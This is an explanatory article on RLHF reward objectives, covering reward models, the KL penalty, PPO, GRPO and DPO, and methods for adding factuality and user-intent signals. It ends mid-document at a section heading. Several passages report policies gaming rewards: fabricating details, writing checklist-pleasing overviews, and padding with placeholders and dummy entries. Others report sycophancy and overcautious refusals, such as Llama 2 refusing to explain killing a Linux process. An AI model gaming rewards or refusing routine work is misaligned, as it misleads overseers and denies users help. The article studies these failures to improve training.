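# Incorporating factuality and user intent into the reward objective of RLHF

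## How RLHF sets its training objective, and why truth and intent need their own signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Before RLHF, the model learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vast body of text, mostly from the web. This first stage, called pretraining, does not make the model useful in conversation. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to show what later training has to fix.

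Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers who use RLHF collect these choices, train a model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the first model scores highly. These scores are only a loose measure of whether an answer is true or serves the user's purpose. Developers can add signals for those two properties to the training objective, which is fairly compact mathematically.

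### Three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard RLHF method. Their models, InstructGPT, started from OpenAI's GPT-3.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model, π_ref.

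Labelers then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The team used these pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts human preference.

Policy optimisation is the last step, and it needs no new human labels. The policy, written π, is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts π to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

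Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than earlier ones. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several stages and says it mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer stage uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Factual claims in ordinary prose fit neither stage well, because they are right or wrong, like mathematical answers, but no simple program can check them.

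### What the reward model learns

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r the one the rater rejected. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

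loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward each other nearly three times as strongly.

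The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would produce the same results as any other pair one point apart. The scale therefore has no fixed zero and no level above which a response is correct. Both answers about the bridge may give the wrong year, but the pair is still a valid training example, and training raises the score of the less bad answer. Lambert says that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but often not correct.

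### The objective and the algorithms that pursue it

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to produce some response, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.14 from that response's reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is a fitted approximation, and optimising hard against it finds responses that score well because of its errors. Setting β is a large enough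 problem to need separate treatment.

Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the objective, which rewarded the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. They needed it because RLHF had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. The practice of adding terms to this objective therefore dates back to the canonical recipe.

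InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a second network predicted, and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less. It also clips the updates to discourage large changes to the policy from any one batch of responses.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), developed at DeepSeek, drops the second network and compares responses with one another. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take four responses with rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. Rewards of 1.03, 1.01,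 1.00 and 1.00 would give the same four advantages, so a tiny difference in a noisy score can count as much as a real gap. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation to remove this bias.

When GRPO uses one reward score for a whole response, every token in that response receives the same advantage, so an invented sentence in an otherwise excellent answer is reinforced along with the rest. If every response in a group contains the same false date and receives the same score, the advantages are all zero, and training on that group does not correct the error.

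Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and trains the policy directly on stored pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This is simpler and takes less compute. But basic DPO never scores new responses during training, so a signal about facts can enter only through which response in each pair is labelled as chosen.

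### Why the score is a poor measure of truth

RLHF optimises the reward r, which is based on raters' choices between a few pieces of text. Checking each claim in a paragraph can take an afternoon, far longer than reading it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. They observed that judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Their labelers found subtle hallucinations (false statements that look plausible at a glance) so hard to spot that the team did not try to test directly whether browsing had reduced them.

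Length, layout and confident detail, by contrast, are visible at once. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists verbosity, formatting habits, prefix bias and sycophancy among the known biases of preference data. Prefix bias is the outsized influence of a response's opening on the choice, and sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

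A hypothetical example shows how such a bias turns into a training incentive. Suppose an extra specific detail adds 1 point to a response's score because raters like detail, and a rater who notices that the detail is false takes off 3 points, but only one rater in five notices. A fabricated detail then earns, on average, 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 points, so the policy gains by making things up even though no rater likes falsehood.

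Noisy labels make the problem harder to see. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum accuracy for reward models at 60 to 75%. Some of the disagreement between labelers is taste, and some must come from one rater catching a mistake that another missed, but a single score cannot separate the two.

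Telling raters to value honesty is of limited help. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same model gave a hedged but nonsensical answer about what "some experts believe" the benefits are.

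Preference training can improve accuracy. In the InstructGPT study, RLHF roughly halved the hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks, from 41% for GPT-3 to 21%. In these tasks, such as summarisation, the output should contain only information from the input, and the rate is the share of outputs in which labelers found made-up information. But raters can check these outputs against the source text on their screen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues called the gains small but significant, and their smallest model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The most natural reading is that preferences carry much more information about truth when responses are easy to check.

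In that study, the team told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones the team used to judge the finished policy.

### Why it is a poor measure of intent

User intent means what the user wants from the exchange, including requirements left unsaid. The person who labels a response is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user meant. The labelers also could not see the context in which a prompt arose. OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts, were often building products for other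 people, whose wishes might differ from theirs. For example, a company may want users to spend longer on its platform, while the users themselves may not want to.

In WebGPT, raters' criteria displaced users' purposes. Its questions came mostly from ELI5, a Reddit forum whose name stands for "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues noted that people go there for original, simplified explanations rather than answers already on the web, and that they did not want their labelers to judge answers by that standard. This simplification was sensible for their research, but it means the ratings cannot measure whether the person asking got what they came for.

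Raters also tend to judge a single moment in a conversation. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt, though some collect one at every turn. That preference doesn't reflect what happens next, such as the user replying "no, I meant the other file". Lambert and Calandra call the general problem objective mismatch, where the reward model fits a closed set of preferences that doesn't match the end users, while developers take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. One of their examples is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused, on safety grounds, to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

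Lambert lists as an open question whether users should label the responses to their own prompts. Users know what they wanted, but they may reward answers that agree with them, which would encourage sycophancy. They are also badly placed to check the facts, since they often asked because they didn't know the answer. An expert with a search engine can check the facts but has to guess the user's purpose. Perhaps the best argument for collecting judgments of truth and intent separately is that no single rater is well placed to provide both.

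### Early attempts, and the general form

Early work on such signals dates from late 2021 to early 2022. InstructGPT's stated aim was to follow the user's intent, both explicit (do what the instruction says) and implicit (stay truthful, avoid harm), but it combined everything into one preference score. WebGPT collected quotations from web pages as it browsed, and labelers judged its answers against those references instead of doing their own research. They preferred its best answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), separated the judgement into parts. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quoted evidence supported it before stating a preference. The reward model learned to predict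 the preference and, as an auxiliary task, the two marks. Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual search questions and 67% of the time on ELI5 questions. When the system declined the third of questions on which it was least confident, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

Both teams acknowledged that a claim can be supported by cited evidence and still be false. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing. In one answer, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and affirmed that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Menick and colleagues found that their system could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Cited evidence makes it feasible for raters to judge answers, but the reward then depends partly on the quality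 of that evidence.

The general form that later designs share, in one version or another, gives each concern its own term:

r(x, y) = r_preference(x, y) + r_intent(x, y) + r_fact(x, y)

The policy then maximises the average of this sum, minus the same KL penalty as before. The designer has to decide whether r_intent takes as input the prompt alone, the whole conversation, or the user's later reactions. For r_fact, the designer must choose whether to check the response as a whole or each claim in it, what evidence to check against, and how to score "I don't know" relative to right and wrong answers. The scores can be simply added, or combined with weights or gates. Simple addition can give one score much more influence than another, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural unit. If preference scores within a group of responses range over four points and the factual score runs from 0 to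 1, the factual score will rarely decide which response ranks highest. The designer must also set β and find a way to test whether the combined reward favours what it should.

The terms also overlap. Raters' choices already give some reward for sounding well informed, so r_fact has to outweigh that reward on the claims the raters could not check. In the invented example above, it has to outweigh 0.4 points for every fabricated detail.

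## Extracting what the user wants and scoring responses against it

A reward term for intent needs a target to compare responses with. InstructGPT's labelers relied on unwritten guesses about what the writer of a prompt wanted. To build a separate r_intent, a designer has to write such guesses down and find a way to score responses against them.

Inferring what a user wants is hard because people with different goals write the same words. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Should I change my job?" One person asking this wants to compare options, so a list of pros and cons helps. Another is exhausted and wants help working out why, which the list doesn't provide.

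Statisticians call a quantity like this a hidden variable: it shapes the data but never appears in it. If d is the dialogue so far, I is an intent the user might have, and s(y, I) measures how well response y serves that intent, the ideal reward averages over the possibilities:

r_intent(d, y) = Σ P(I | d) · s(y, I), summed over the possible intents I

In practice designers usually take one estimate of I and score against it as though it were certain.

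### Reading intent from the text

In an invented dialogue, a tenant asks an assistant to write something to the landlord about the heating. The assistant drafts a stern letter that cites housing law and threatens to withhold rent. The tenant replies that the heating has been off since Tuesday, that there is a baby at home, and that they don't want to fall out with the landlord. In a third message, the tenant asks for something short enough to text.

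A language model can first summarise what the tenant wants. If it reads the whole transcript, most of the text will be the assistant's, and it may conclude that the tenant wants to make a legal threat. Summarising only the user's turns avoids this. In training, the policy writes the assistant's turns, so excluding them also prevents those turns from influencing the standard used to score the policy.

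The drawback is that users refer back to the assistant's replies. A request like "the second one, but cheaper" is unclear without the list it refers to. A sensible compromise is to let the summariser use the assistant's turns to interpret such phrases, but to accept a requirement only if something the user wrote supports it.

A one-sentence summary is hard to score against, so the next step is to split the goal into parts. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this to train a model that plays the user, using 199,249 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI assistants. One language model described each user's overall goal, and others listed its sub-goals. When a judge model looked for the sub-goals in real users' own messages, it found 96% of them on average. The remaining 4% must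 be sub-goals that the extractor got wrong or the judge overlooked, and either error would carry over into a reward based on those sub-goals.

In the same data, users in real conversations of up to six turns had disclosed only 56% of their sub-goals by the end of their first message, so that message is not enough to extract what the user wants.

Sub-goals can also be used to reward progress. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sub-goal 1 if the dialogue has fulfilled it, 0.5 if it has partly fulfilled it and 0 if it has not. If R_t is the total after turn t, the reward for that turn is R_t − R_(t−1). These differences add up to the final total, so a reply that scores well at the expense of later turns does not increase the overall reward. The system uses this reward to choose which of several language models should answer each turn,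 but a designer could also train a single policy on it.

Sub-goals can depend on one another. *Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of planning a trip, where an assistant that asks about activities before it knows the destination may end up suggesting diving in Okinawa in December. The team compiled 429 common intents, and human reviewers checked which elements of each had to come first. Their system asks about independent elements together, in one table, and leaves dependent ones for later turns. Compared with Mistral-Interact, an earlier model that asks clarifying questions, it raised users' ratings of the interaction by 14.4% and cut their average task time by 34.8%.

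When there is only one message to go on, the policy can do the inferring itself. Amirizaniani and colleagues train a model to write out a numbered list of possible intents before it answers. The reward scores only the final answer, so nobody has to label the true intent:

r = λ₁ · r_pers − λ₂ · r_contrast − λ₃ · r_length

Here r_pers is the share of credit the answer earns on a list of points this user wanted addressed. The contrast term penalises an answer for resembling, and for scoring below, the answer the frozen reference model gives without inferring intent. The length term discourages long-winded statements of intent. On LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personal questions, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of about 7.5% across six models.

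That result should be discounted somewhat. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. The questions also came with a narrative explaining the user's situation, which is more than most people type. And the contrast term penalizes a response for resembling the plain answer even when the user wanted the plain answer.

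### Rewarding good questions

A summariser can't recover what the user never wrote, but the assistant can ask for it, and a designer can reward the assistant for asking well. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question users before handing the task to a deep research agent. Such an agent may browse for half an hour and then write a long report, so a misunderstanding wastes far more time than in a chat, where the user can correct it at once.

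To get hidden intents with known answers, the team started from 50 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They deleted explicit constraints from each task to produce a vague query, and kept the deleted constraints as "shallow" intents. They then searched the benchmark's grading rubrics for preferences that the original task never stated, and called these "deep" intents. They arranged the resulting questions in a graph and followed different paths through it to turn the 50 tasks into 2,347 dialogue turns.

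Each question the model asks earns a reward of

2 · S + F if there is no penalty, or −2 · P + F if there is

S is the similarity between the question and the closest intent in a target set of intents worth eliciting at that point in the dialogue. The team measures it by turning both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and comparing their directions. F is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. P is the sum of penalties for repeating a question, drifting off topic, and restating the user's query without learning anything.

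A single question with a similarity of 0.7 therefore scores 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4. The repetition penalty is twice the number of repeats so far, counting the current one, so the first repeated question scores −2 × 2 + 1 = −3 and the second −7. The off-topic penalty counts only earlier off-topic questions, so, as written, the first one incurs no penalty.

Luo and colleagues tested the trained model with a simulated user who answered from a fixed list of intents. About 36% of the model's questions matched a true intent, and together they covered 27% of the list. (One passage of the paper swaps these definitions, but the results for longer and shorter dialogues fit the definitions used here.) The figures for OpenAI's built-in clarification step were 11% and 7%. The reports also improved. With Google's Gemini research agent, the overall score on held-out DeepResearch Bench tasks rose from 39.4 without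 clarification to 45.3 with it.

The penalties mattered only in live interaction. Without them, the model scored just as well on recorded dialogues, but in conversation with the simulated user, the share of its questions that matched an intent fell from 36% to 13%. Replacing the embedding similarity with a language-model judge lowered the share even more, to below 4%. Embedding similarity is a crude measure, so its advantage is surprising. Luo and colleagues attribute it to a more stable training signal.

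The gains may partly reflect the model learning what this benchmark's graders look for, since the deep intents came from the same kind of rubric that later graded the reports. On Rigorous Bench, a separate set of tasks, the Gemini agent's quality score rose only from 60.5 to 62.5, though Luo and colleagues attribute the weaker results there to tasks that depend on very recent knowledge. The reward also includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. The best results came with nine rounds of questions, and many people would give up well before that.

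CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this trade-off by scoring a reply on its effect on later turns. A user simulator continues the conversation from the reply, and the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. In Liao and colleagues' version, the reward for a clarifying question is the average score over sampled continuations, including the final output.

A made-up example shows how this can determine whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the assistant can either draft an answer now or ask one question first. Drafting leads to an outcome worth 1 if the assistant guesses correctly what the user wants, and 0.6 if it guesses wrong and has to be corrected. Asking leads to an outcome worth 0.9, because the answer will be right but the user has had to wait. If the assistant guesses correctly half the time, drafting is worth 0.8 on average, so asking is better.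 If it guesses correctly nine times in ten, drafting is worth 0.96 and is the better choice. A reward based only on the current reply can't distinguish these two cases.

Luo and colleagues used CollabLLM as a baseline. It matched fewer intents than their own model, with 18% of its questions matching one. It also led to lower overall report scores on DeepResearch Bench, but its quality scores on Rigorous Bench were very slightly higher for two of the four research agents.

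This approach depends entirely on the simulated user, and simulated users are not very lifelike. Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and fooled at least one of three detectors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, produced valid conversations 6.7% of the time. UserLM-2.0, the simulator Gul and colleagues trained, reached 46.2%, and real conversations reached 80.2%.

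Two assistants prompted to simulate users disclosed 70 to 77% of their sub-goals in the first message, compared with 56% for real users. A policy trained with these simulators will learn that it has less to ask about than it would with real users.

### Checklists

The most direct way to score a response against an estimate of what the user wants is to turn the estimate into yes/no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) calls this reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. With an ideal checklist, a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes.

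The team tried two ways of listing an instruction's requirements. In the direct method, a language model reads the instruction and lists them. In the candidate-based method, smaller models first write responses of varying quality, and a larger model reads them, lists the ways a response can fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The second method tends to find requirements that are easy to miss until a response breaks them.

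The team compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand and preferred the candidate-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The biggest difference was in whether each item tested only one thing (90% against 68%). Human and automatic judges disagreed about which method covered the instruction more fully. The advantage of candidate-based checklists was clearer in training. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with up to five constraints, the untrained model satisfied every constraint 71.4% of the time. Training with direct checklists raised that to 72.8%, and training with candidate-based ones raised it to 75.3%.

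A 72-billion-parameter judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the team takes the mean. If a program can check the item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, the team averages in the program's score of 0 or 100. The response's total is the weighted average of its item scores. The team sampled two responses to each of 130,000 WildChat instructions, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO. Scoring took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

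Breaking the question up into a checklist clearly helped the judge. When the same judge scored responses without a checklist, training on its scores made the model slightly worse on FollowBench (70.3%) and on InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions (from 78.1% to 76.1%). Training with checklists raised the InFoBench score to 84.1%.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Training with Skywork, a strong conventional reward model, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5% to 44.8%, while training with checklists raised it to only 36.2%. But Skywork lowered the scores on FollowBench and on the strict version of IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check. Checklists were the only signal in the comparison that improved the model on all five benchmarks, which is a narrower claim than the title's.

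Some scored examples show why the team used both a judge and a program. In one, the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the response was garbled, with fragments of several languages and stray symbols. The program and the judge without a checklist both gave it full marks, but the judge with a checklist gave it 0.

Checklists led to their own form of reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Such an overview could score well by mentioning what the checklist requires. For example, "This message will politely ask for a repair and mention that the heating failed on Tuesday" touches on several of the tenant's requirements, but it isn't a message the tenant can send. To fix this, the team added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, for whether the response addresses the request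 directly, without excess or off-topic material, and suits the context.

### Requiring the intent as well as the rules

A weighted average lets a response make up for missing the point by doing well on details. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, remove that possibility by making the reward all-or-nothing:

R = 1 if the response passes every constraint check AND fulfils the intent; otherwise R = 0

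Scripts check constraints such as format and length, while a language model judges criteria such as style. The second condition is a module called IntentCheck, which has a language model infer the purpose of the instruction and judge whether the response achieves it, without considering the detailed constraints.

Their example is an instruction to write a title for a blog post and wrap it in double angle brackets. A script that looks for the brackets will accept `<<title>>`. IntentCheck should reject it because it contains no actual title.

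To measure this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite known shortcuts: copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating a letter to reach a word count, or copying section markers. A script flags any response that uses one of these shortcuts. The team kept the traps out of the reward because a policy trained on them could learn only to avoid detection.

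IntentCheck reportedly reduced the share of traps that caught the model from 14.53% to 7.60%. Training with scripts alone led to a peak rate of about 66%. One version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of cheating, so the benchmark did not detect the problem. The complete method still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%.

All-or-nothing rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from when every response in a group fails. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model attempt each training instruction several times beforehand, and kept only the instructions with a pass rate in a middle range. Removing the filter for instructions that were too hard lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points. Replacing the judge's list of specific questions with a single overall question lowered it by almost as much, which agrees with the checklist results.

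### Rewarding the search query

In a system that searches before it answers, the query is a visible sign of how the model has understood the user. If a conversation about wind energy in Denmark continues with "what about Spain?", a search for those exact words is unlikely to find much. Lupart, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2025), in *ChatR1*, reward the policy for searching for what the user meant:

R = R_answer + α · R_intent

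R_answer measures the word overlap between the final answer and a reference answer. R_intent measures the overlap between the search query and a rewrite of the question that makes sense on its own, ideally one written by a person. If the policy issues several queries, only the highest-scoring one counts, so it can explore without losing reward.

The overlap measure is F1, which combines the share of the query's words that appear in the rewrite with the share of the rewrite's words that appear in the query. Suppose the rewrite is the seven-word "how much wind energy does Spain produce". The query "Spain wind energy production" has four words and shares three, so F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 7) = 0.55. The query "what about Spain" has three words and shares one, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 7) = 0.2. The best value of α was 0.2, so the better query adds 0.11 to the reward and the worse one adds 0.04. This small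 difference gives the policy some guidance even when both searches lead to a wrong answer.

The team tested a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the intent term on five datasets of conversational questions. The term raised the F1 score of the answers by 2.2 points on average. The score rose by 5 points on TopiOCQA, whose conversations often change topic, but fell by 0.4 points on MultiDoc2Dial, which draws on government documents. Rewarding the policy for finding relevant passages worked less well than rewarding it for its query. Lupart and colleagues point out that a passage reward mixes the search engine's mistakes with the policy's, and that human labels of relevant passages are incomplete.

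### Building relevance into the reward model

The methods so far score intent separately. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CARP to include intent in the training of the preference reward model. CARP is based on the idea that one should be able to infer a prompt from a response that addresses it.

A decoder takes features of a response and predicts the embedding of the prompt. It was trained on 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources. The four responses share mostly their subject and vary in padding and flattery, so the decoder learns to ignore style. Its squared prediction error, s, is low when the response closely reflects the prompt.

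This error then enters the Bradley-Terry loss. With r_c and r_r as the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and s_c and s_r as their errors,

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r + k · (s_c − s_r))

The errors are fixed by this stage, so training can change only the scores r. If the chosen response reflects the prompt better, s_c − s_r is negative, and the reward model has to move the scores further apart to compensate. The sign is therefore correct, even though a large error in the chosen response seems to make the loss smaller.

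If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, training pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. An error term of −1 raises that strength to 1 − σ(0), or 0.5. An error term of +1, which means that raters chose the less relevant response, lowers it to 0.12. The model therefore learns more when raters choose the more relevant response than when they choose the less relevant one. The trained score is close to the ordinary score minus k · s, so a poor match with the prompt lowers the score.

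RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. CARP raised a 9-billion-parameter model's weighted average on this benchmark from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of the gain came from reasoning (82.9% to 89.9%) and difficult chat comparisons (63.4% to 68.9%), while ordinary chat and safety each fell by about 1.5 points. CARP also greatly reduced the bias toward longer responses. Given a long and a short version of the same content, the ordinary reward model scored the short one higher only about a quarter of the time, compared with about half the time for the CARP model.

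The decoder measures relevance rather than quality. It gave a good response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it gave the response that raters chose a lower error than the one they rejected 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds information that human labels lack. It also means that the decoder will score two answers much the same even if they give different years for the opening of a bridge, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may reward a false answer on the right topic.

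Refusals need separate handling because a good refusal of a dangerous request may share little with the prompt, so its error is high, while a harmful answer follows the prompt closely. Lu and colleagues therefore drop the error term and use the ordinary loss when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. Differences in error are generally so small that k is set to 64,000. Even at the threshold, the term would add 320 points to the gap, and the reward model would learn nothing from the raters' preference for the refusal.

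The theory behind CARP also assumes that style is independent of what the user wants, which is often untrue. For the tenant, a friendly tone and a short message are much of the request.

### From a dialogue to a score, and how a wrong guess reverses it

The tenant's three messages can be turned into a five-item checklist. Suppose the policy then produces two responses. Response A is a friendly 45-word text that asks for a repair and says when the heating failed, but doesn't mention the baby. Response B is a formal 180-word letter that includes all the facts, sets a deadline and cites housing law. The scores below are invented, but the arithmetic comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

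| Requirement | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask the landlord to repair the heating? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Does it say the heating has been off since Tuesday? | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Does it mention the baby? | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Is it friendly and free of threats? | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Is it under 60 words? | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **84** | **62** |

Response A correctly gets the higher reward. If the reward required passing all five items, both responses would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from the comparison.

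Several of these items are guesses. The tenant asked for something "short enough to text", and the extractor turned that into a 60-word limit. The tenant may have mentioned the baby only to explain the urgency to the assistant, in which case response A was right to leave it out.

Suppose the extractor also read the legal threats in the assistant's first draft and took them as a sign of what the tenant wanted. The fourth item becomes "Is it firm, and does it mention the tenant's legal rights?" Response A scores 5 on this item and B scores 100. The averages are now 64 for A and 82.5 for B, so one wrong item out of five has reversed the ranking. In a GRPO group containing just these two responses, A's advantage goes from +1 to −1. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the letter the tenant had tried to avoid, while the measured reward rises.

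One defence is to return to averaging over possible intents. If the designer gives the friendly reading a probability of 70% and the firm one 30%, response A scores 78 and B scores 68, so A still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. This requires a second checklist and believable probabilities. A later message from the tenant, or the tenant's reaction to either draft, would help show which reading is right. Neither would show whether the heating really failed on Tuesday, which requires fact-checking.

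Extraction mistakes that vary from one prompt to the next partly cancel out over a large training set, but consistent mistakes bias the policy. If the extractor always lists thoroughness as something the user wants, whatever the user wrote, training will produce a long-winded policy.

Lupart and colleagues measured how poor estimates of intent affect training. TopiOCQA has no human rewrites, so they had three language models of different quality write them, and trained a separate policy on each set. The policy trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites reached an answer F1 of 29.4, compared with 27.7 for Mistral's, 24.7 for those of T5, an older model, and 24.4 for a policy trained with no intent reward. T5's rewrites therefore gave almost no benefit in F1, and on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the policy trained on them scored lower than the one with no intent reward (71.7 against 73.0).

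## Learning intent from users' reactions and follow-up messages

A user's reaction to an answer gives the designer evidence about intent that the original request didn't contain. If the tenant copies the friendly draft and leaves, the friendly reading was probably right. If the tenant replies "shorter, and no legal stuff", they have said most of what they want. Deployed assistants collect huge numbers of these reactions without paying anyone to label them. But most users never react, and a reaction can mean several things.

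### What a reaction can reveal

Written follow-ups are common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 27% retried the previous request with some feedback, such as an added detail or a complaint, and 5% repeated it without adding anything. Only 1.25% praised the response.

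*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative follow-ups into four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out that the response is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for missing information. An explained correction is the most useful to a designer because it specifies what should change, which a user who only says "That's wrong" doesn't do. A rephrased request is more ambiguous, since the original request may have been unclear.

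A follow-up can also add a requirement that nobody could have inferred from the original request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a reasonable answer, and a policy that learned to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse. They had a model evaluate real feedback, and it judged that only 47.9% of cases should apply to every user who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86% of them.

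Even finding the feedback is error-prone. Liu and colleagues' best prompt for GPT-4o-mini chose the right category out of six for 49% of messages in conversations they had labelled by hand. They also found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these requests, they saw users praising the model for answering inappropriate ones.

Hearts and copies come with no text explaining them. A heart on the tenant's draft could be for its tone, its length or its sympathy about the baby. A copied answer was probably useful, although the user may have copied it to check a claim or to show a friend a mistake.

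### Training on heart reactions

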